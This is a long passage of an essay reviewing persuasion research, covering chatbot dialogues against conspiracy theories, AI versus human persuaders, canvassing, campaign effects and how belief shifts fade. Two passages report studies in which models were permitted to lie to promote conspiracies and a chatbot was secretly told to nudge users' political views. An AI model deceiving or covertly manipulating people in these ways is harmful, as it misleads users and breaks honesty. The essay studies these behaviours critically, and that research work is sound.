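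Another team got a different result in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, where the chatbot offered no facts but asked people why they believed their theory and then what doubts they had about it. Belief fell about as much among people who used the chatbot as among those who only wrote down their reasons or their doubts. It also fell when people reflected on ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

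This seems to contradict *Just the facts*, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers selected people who had rated their belief between 6 and 9 out of 10 and compared each person's rating before and after. They had no group that answered twice without reflecting, so regression to the mean could account for some of the fall. It's also plausible that thinking about a belief loosens it when the person already has doubts. The most conspiracy-minded participants didn't change at all, whereas in Costello's experiments belief among similar people still fell by about 9 points after they heard counter-evidence.

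*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested whether giving people the facts changes their beliefs as much as a conversation does. The study took place in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, when some Democrats thought the attempt was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Among 789 people with such views, a five-round conversation reduced belief more than a fact sheet about the shooting did. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had had the conversation were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about the new attempt.

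The first conversation couldn't have covered the facts of the second attempt, so participants must have taken something more general from it. An analysis of the wording suggests that the AI encouraged caution and critical thinking as well as rebutting claims. It may have had few established facts to use only days after the shooting. A tailored conversation usually contains more material than a fact sheet and takes longer to read, so this comparison doesn't show that tailoring itself made the difference.

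### Whether it matters who seems to be arguing

People may find it easier to concede a point to a chatbot than to a person, because a chatbot belongs to no party and won't gloat. Martin might admit to it what he wouldn't admit to his friend. If that is why these conversations succeed, we can learn little from them about argument between people.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though an AI wrote all the replies. The label made no detectable difference, nor did making the AI sound more human. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly meant a person, and 21% suspected an AI.

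Conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points in this experiment, while other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by only 5. Everyone heard arguments against their belief, so there is no control group to show how much of either fall would have happened anyway, though this doesn't affect the comparison between the labels.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) thought that labelling a chatbot as an AI or a human might matter more when the subject affects people personally. They recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine who believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social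 worker. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

The second figure is probably too high. The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and such people may be harder to persuade in general. If all 87 had changed no more than the control group, adding them back to the roughly 180 who remained would reduce the effect of the human label to about 9.3 points, not far above the effect of the AI. This is an extreme assumption, but no similar exclusion removed sceptics from the AI group.

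*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports the reverse, that an AI label makes people easier to persuade. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI again wrote every reply and argued against whatever the participant had said first. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more. People described an AI's position as fixed, or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

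Stanford (2025) describes related experiments in which participants all read the same message opposing their view on an issue such as vaccination. They were more open to it if they thought an AI had written it.

These findings conflict, but their topics differ so much that each could be right for its own topic. Few people have much at stake in when they exercise, while someone who refused a vaccine has already acted on her belief and may look harder at who is telling her she was wrong. In any case, people changed their minds whether they thought their partner was human or knew it was an AI, so the machine's supposed neutrality can't be the main reason the conversations work.

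People's beliefs about the AI's motives do matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic claim that they accepted but most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits people claim for it. Before the conversation, some of them read a warning that ChatGPT's training had biased it against their own party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one. Among people who had held the claim firmly, 34% completely reversed their view without the warning and 22% with it.

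By Bayes' rule, people should change their views less after such a warning. Those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, much as Taber and Lodge's students did when they met an argument they disliked. That could be partisan defensiveness or sensible caution toward an untrustworthy source. Their views still changed nearly three-quarters as much as those of people who read no warning.

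### Beliefs tied to a group or a moral view

In one preregistered experiment, conversations with an AI substantially reduced Americans' belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. Facts might be expected to do little against such beliefs because they often go with hostility to a whole group of people, whereas a theory about Kennedy's death is rarely part of who someone is. The 1,224 participants all believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and either discussed it with an AI that argued against it or joined one of two control groups. The conversation also improved views of Jews among people who had started with an unfavourable one, even though the AI's task was to correct the facts.

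For many Republicans, believing that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election is a sign of which side they are on, so Kahan's theory predicts that they will protect the belief. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed it. One chatbot chose facts to answer the claim each person had made, and another also appealed to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The added appeal to values made no significant difference.

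The firmest deniers moved the most, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Ruling that out would require comparing firm deniers who argued with the AI to equally firm deniers who didn't.

The pattern would also be surprising if everyone gave the arguments equal weight. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 against a belief lowers 60% confidence to 40%, but 95% confidence only to 89%. If firm deniers really did move further in percentage points, they must have found the arguments much stronger than the waverers did. Perhaps they had never heard a detailed reply before, while the waverers had already taken one into account.

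Deep canvassing takes almost the opposite approach. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks about her views without judging them, then exchanges personal stories with her. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a single conversation of about ten minutes in Miami had reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

They then tested which part mattered in experiments published in 2020, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters, some of them about unauthorized immigrants. Conversations that contained only arguments had no effect on attitudes to immigrants. Adding a non-judgmental exchange of stories to the same conversations changed attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 of a standard deviation. Their later work suggests that the effect comes more from hearing about the experiences of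 someone in the group than from being asked to recall a similar experience of one's own.

Facts worked on conspiracy theories even without rapport, while arguments about immigration failed without stories, but the two kinds of conversation had different targets. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so a fact can count directly against it. An attitude to immigrants may rest more on fear, or on never having met any, than on a claim that a canvasser could correct. A story about an immigrant's life is also evidence. It may be the most informative thing that a voter who has never met an immigrant hears, though one example can easily mislead her.

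The canvassers' arguments were probably also much less detailed than the AI's, since nobody can recite hundreds of words of tailored evidence on a doorstep. It isn't clear how persuasive canvassers would be if they could.

At least one good experiment has tested whether argument can change moral convictions. Three philosophers, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, assigned 1,332 university students to read and discuss either an argument against eating meat or an argument for giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The share of the first group's campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the second group's didn't change.

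Moral argument can therefore change both opinions and behaviour. But most of those students had probably never thought hard about meat, and few would have lost a friend by deciding that eating it was wrong. Martin's view that murderers deserve to die may be much older and more considered. Religious belief is likely to be even harder to change. The conspiracy experiments don't show that eight minutes of tailored evidence would weaken a Catholic's belief in transubstantiation, since she already expects the consecrated bread to look the same.

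### How much information a person can deliver

If facts persuade people, a well-informed human should be able to do what the chatbots do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had an average of eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a non-political conversation.

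| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

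The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and made it wait as long as a human would, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. They conclude that the AI wins by delivering more information faster. The word limit must also have left less room for explanation and answering objections, so the number of facts may not fully explain the AI's advantage.

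That explains why the AI persuades better than people do, but not most of its effect, since it kept about 70% of that effect even with the limit. This fits the finding in *Just the facts* that a concise chatbot still works. If Martin's friend knows the subject well and has found out Martin's reasons, he can probably do most of what the AI does, at least in writing, without producing 300 words a second.

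The issues in this experiment were ordinary policy questions, and the debaters had picked the ones they expected to argue best. So the results are better evidence about persuading the general public than about changing entrenched beliefs. Still, of the people who began by opposing the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

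### Whether the truth has an advantage

Mill expected wrong opinions to yield to fact and argument. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, they often did, but the chatbots were nearly always arguing for the truth. If an equally fluent chatbot could convince people of falsehoods just as easily, these results would show only that people respond to plausible arguments, whether or not they are good.

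Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie. Across several models, the AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

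Arguing for the truth worked better in some respects. People who heard the case against the theory were more likely to change their minds substantially. The researchers later corrected the people whom the AI had misled, and this undid the damage. Hearing the case against the theory also made participants' practice social media posts much more accurate, while hearing the case for it made little difference to their accuracy.

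Instructing the AI to say only what was accurate also made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that its success had depended heavily on false or misleading claims. Accurate arguments therefore seem to favour the truth, but someone who hears an invented fact in conversation can't tell that it is invented. Most people can't check a claim about the temperature at which a steel beam melts, as they can the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, so they have to take it on trust.

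The participants in these four experiments started out unsure, so the results don't show that an AI could talk a firm sceptic into a conspiracy theory. But they weaken one optimistic reading of the earlier work. If a chatbot can make either side sound convincing, then how convincing it sounds is almost no evidence that it's right (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Scott Alexander had the same problem with a persuasive book of crank history. Anyone who wants to learn from such a conversation has to look up some of the claims, and few people in any of these experiments probably had much reason to.

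## Do changes of mind last and happen outside experiments?

Experimenters pay people to read articles they might have skipped and to keep talking to a chatbot that disagrees with them. Martin's friend has to hope that the death penalty comes up at dinner, and that Martin listens and remembers the point a month later. Some experimental effects last for weeks or months, including those of the opinion articles and the conspiracy conversations, but in both cases researchers made sure that people heard the argument.

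### Eight weeks of arguing in passing

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people come across the arguments by chance. They built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks, such as planning trips. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

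For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. Eight weeks later, everyone answered three questions about basic income. One of these two groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and answered the questions again.

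| | Shift in attitudes | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of passing remarks | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The effect of the passing remarks was so small that its margin of error just touched zero.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it, while many of the passing remarks were days or weeks old by then. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

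### Why the remarks did so little

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and a list of suggested topics, which raised the share to 60% by the end. People in the group still averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

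The chatbot also said little about basic income when it got the chance, about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, each passing remark should have had about a quarter of the open conversation's effect, or 0.09 standard deviations, and 1.2 of them should have had an effect of 0.11. The actual effect was less than a third of that, and even the top of its margin of error was 0.069. The remarks' rarity and brevity matter, but they probably don't fully explain why the effect was so small.

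Some of the effect may have faded. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't choose who had a recent opening.

People may also have paid little attention. Someone who wants help with a household budget can skim past a remark about basic income, but can't easily ignore the whole subject of a conversation. An open conversation also lets people raise objections and hear replies. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message.

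This experiment is weak evidence against gradual persuasion, because people heard only 1.2 arguments on average in eight weeks. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to argue. The top third heard 1.9 arguments on average and the bottom third 0.8, yet the top third's views shifted no more than the bottom third's. But if 1.2 arguments produce a shift of 0.034, one more would add only about 0.03, which this comparison could easily have missed.

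The study also did not test deeply held beliefs. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

### What election campaigns achieve

Political campaigns have been trying to persuade people in everyday life for much longer. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on leaflets, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements, and added nine new ones. The table gives the average effects in the 40 earlier experiments.

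| When campaigns contacted voters | Effect in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| General election, in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier, with a survey soon afterwards | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier, with a later survey | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Party primary | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The first figure means that contact late in a general election wins over roughly one voter in 800. The average effect in the nine new experiments was also about zero. The main exceptions were campaigns that worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. Some of these campaigns opposed a candidate with unpopular positions.

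Persuasion early in a campaign seems to fade. In one experiment, leaflets sent months before a state election raised support by three points, but the gain had vanished by the time the election was near. The same leaflets had no clear effect when sent close to the vote. The effect of television advertisements for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, disappeared within a week. In Ohio in 2016, doorstep conversations in late August increased support for the Democratic Senate candidate, but that effect was also gone by election day.

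Kalla and Broockman think that by the last weeks of a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have already come across most of the arguments they care about. Ballot measures have no party labels. If campaigning fails to persuade voters late in a general election, they could be too loyal to listen, but the failure is also what we should expect if they follow Bayes' rule, because a leaflet that repeats what a voter already knows has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

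Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to separate these explanations with four survey experiments on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. According to the abstract in Democracy Chronicles' *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, voters were easier to persuade about the candidate they knew less about, and messages with more information were more persuasive. Some messages led people to desert their party. So small campaign effects don't show that voters can't be moved by reasons. But Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, consider large effects very unlikely in real elections, partly because many studies take place when voters' party loyalties aren't fully engaged.

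Most of these experiments measured which candidate people preferred, which, like a yes-or-no question about deterrence, misses smaller changes.

### Getting a hearing

Dutilh Novaes thinks that Mill and his followers concentrate on the quality of arguments and neglect what has to happen before anyone considers them. She describes three stages:

1. Attention. The argument has to reach a person and get noticed among everything else competing for her time.
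2. Choosing whom to engage with. She has to decide that this source is worth hearing, which depends on whether she thinks it competent and well disposed towards her.
3. Engaging with the content. Only now does she try to understand the argument and judge whether it is any good.

An argument that fails at any stage does not change the listener's mind. Dutilh Novaes concludes that arguments can change minds, but only under favourable social conditions, and even then they may not.

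This helps explain why the same chatbot can persuade people in a survey but fail to in daily life. Researchers who pay people to discuss a subject get their attention, and usually their willingness to engage. The passing remarks about basic income often failed at the first stage, since 40% of the group never saw one.

But the second stage may be less demanding than her examples suggest. People became less confident in a conspiracy theory after eight minutes with a machine they had no relationship with. They may only have needed to think the machine wasn't hostile.

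Her examples are two people who abandoned the worldview they grew up with. Megan Phelps-Roper belonged to the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, which her grandfather founded and which is notorious for picketing funerals with anti-gay signs. She met other views at school, but they made little impression on her. In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's message and argued at length with critics, including David Abitbol, a Jewish web designer in Jerusalem. She gradually came to care what some of them thought of her. Some also knew the Bible well, and through these debates she began to see inconsistencies in the church's teaching. She left in November 2012, knowing that she would lose nearly all contact with her family.

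Derek Black's father founded Stormfront, a leading white supremacist website, and Black helped promote the cause from an early age. When students at Black's college found out, most shunned Black, but a few Jewish students kept inviting Black to Friday night dinners. Some argued with Black about the evidence. Black would cite a dozen studies claiming to show racial differences in IQ, and they would reply with 150 newer and better ones and explain the statistics. Over a year or two, Black gave up one claim after another, and publicly renounced white supremacy in 2013.

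Phelps-Roper and Black held these beliefs deeply in every sense, since they were confident of them, reasoned from them and relied on them for their ties to family and friends. So someone can give up even beliefs like these, though it may take years. It also seems important that the critics argued from things each of them already accepted, the Bible for Phelps-Roper and scientific studies for Black.

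The two cases can't show that the arguments changed either person's mind. Both people had also made new friends, and each later had a long-term relationship with someone who had challenged them. They might have grown attached to these people first and found the arguments convincing afterwards. Dutilh Novaes admits that the evidence is mainly their own accounts, and that people often can't tell what changed their minds.

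We also can't tell from these cases how often this happens. Journalists write about the person who left the church, but seldom about the cousin who had the same arguments on Twitter and stayed. To estimate that, researchers would have to follow many believers from the start and count those who never changed their minds.

In an essay for New Humanist (2019), the philosopher Eleanor Gordon-Smith describes spending hours trying to convince men who had catcalled her that women don't enjoy it. They left as sure as ever that catcalling was fine. She also interviewed Dylan, who left a strict religious sect after 26 years when he discovered that his wife had never believed its teachings. Gordon-Smith attributes his change of mind to whom he believed rather than to any counter-evidence. But learning that the person you trust most rejects your belief is a kind of counter-evidence, and Dylan could reasonably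 have given it a lot of weight.

### Whether a changed belief changes its neighbours

If beliefs hang together in a web, as Quine thought, then changing one should affect others. Suppose Martin would be 90% sure that the state should keep the death penalty if he knew it deterred murder, and 70% sure if he knew it didn't. If his confidence in deterrence falls by ten points, his confidence that the state should keep the death penalty ought to fall by two, or one-fifth as much.

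In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) tested whether shifting people's attitude on one political issue also shifts their attitudes on others. They randomly assigned people information and arguments about the first issue only, then asked about the other issues as well. Any movement on those issues would therefore suggest that the change had spread.

Coppock and Green found that changing people's attitudes on one issue had almost no effect on their attitudes on others. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, which corrects some of the published figures, reports significant changes on other issues in only nine of 144 tests, when chance alone would produce about seven. On average, the other attitudes moved −1.7% as far as the target attitude, with a margin of error from −8% to 6%, which rules out movement anywhere near one-fifth as far. The changes in the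 target attitudes were still present a month later.

This may be partly because the other attitudes had little reason to change. In one sample, people's attitudes to issues in different policy areas had an average correlation of only 0.06. But in a second study, the researchers raised an objection based on religious conviction and then asked about related matters, such as same-sex marriage and school prayer. Answers to these questions were usually correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.7, yet the change still didn't spread.

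Even that doesn't prove people are inconsistent. The psychologist Mark Brandt says in an interview with the Niskanen Center that beliefs which go together in society needn't be connected in the same way in any one person's mind. Someone might have learned two views from her party without basing either on the other. She could then change one and have no reason to reconsider the other.

In a later experiment with 2,414 Americans, *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, participants received facts about income inequality or social mobility, and some were told that the two were linked. The facts had large effects on beliefs about the subject they covered but none on related beliefs.

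There are exceptions. Coppock and Green cite the doorstep conversations about transgender people, which also changed voters' opinions on gay rights. The conversations about conspiracy theories also weakened belief in theories they hadn't covered. Perhaps these conversations changed something more general, such as sympathy for a group or trust in a certain kind of explanation.

People can also adjust a second belief when someone points out how it connects to the first. In one of Coppock and Green's samples, 30% of people gave inconsistent answers, such as wanting both smaller government and more social spending. When the researchers pushed people to be more consistent, those who preferred smaller government came to want slightly less spending. Martin may not work out what follows from a point he has conceded, so his friend may have to argue for each consequence separately, as the students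 did with Black.

### Whether small shifts add up

Five arguments took Martin from 5% to 62.7% against deterrence. Each doubled the odds, and he forgot none of them. Suppose instead that part of each shift fades before he hears the next argument. The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers for a belief like Martin's.

On the logarithmic scale, each argument moves him by an amount d, and a fraction f of his total shift fades before the next one. Just after the nth argument, his total shift is:

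d × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ) / f

As n grows, this approaches d / f and never exceeds it. If half the shift fades each time, a thousand arguments will move Martin only twice as far as one does. The table shows how confident he would be that the death penalty doesn't deter murder if he starts at 5% and each argument doubles the odds.

| Share that fades before the next argument | After 1 argument | After 5 | After 10 | Highest he can reach |
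|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 62.7% | 98.2% | No limit below 100% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 47.4% | 82.8% | 98.2% |
| 25% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

If a quarter fades each time, Martin will never change sides, however many good arguments he hears. An observer might think he is protecting his belief, although he gives every argument its full weight when he hears it. If his friend stops arguing, Martin will drift back to 5%.

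The result is very different if part of each shift is permanent. Suppose half of every shift fades before the next argument and the other half never does. Ten arguments then have the same lasting effect as five he never forgets, and leave him at 62.7%. With enough further arguments, he could get as close to certainty as you like. The opinion articles followed roughly this pattern, since their effect halved within ten days and then barely changed.

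The results of another experiment look more like steady fading. Before their main study, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue to some people that social media is good for mental health, while others heard a balanced account. The difference between the groups was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03 after about nine weeks. A loss of about 16% a week fits these figures well, though each has a wide margin of error.

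If that rate were typical, one argument a week could eventually move someone about six times as far as a single argument, but one a month only about twice as far. If a friend raised the death penalty only at Christmas, the effect of each year's argument would have almost worn off by the next.

The effect of an argument can fade because people hear replies to it, not only because they forget it. In an election, the other side also sends leaflets, and a good reply gives a voter a reason to move back. If Martin's uncle answers each of the friend's points a few days later, Martin's confidence may return to its earlier level even though he remembers everything both of them said.

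Few studies have tested repetition directly. In the basic income experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect, but people heard too few arguments for this to mean much. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much heavier exposure, an eight-month programme of social media advertisements against Donald Trump in the 2020 election. The programme cost $8.9 million and had no detectable effect on average turnout. But turnout shows only whether people voted, not whether the advertisements changed their beliefs. To find out whether small shifts add up, researchers would have to give some people one good argument and others a new one every week for months, then keep asking both groups what they believe long after the arguments stop.
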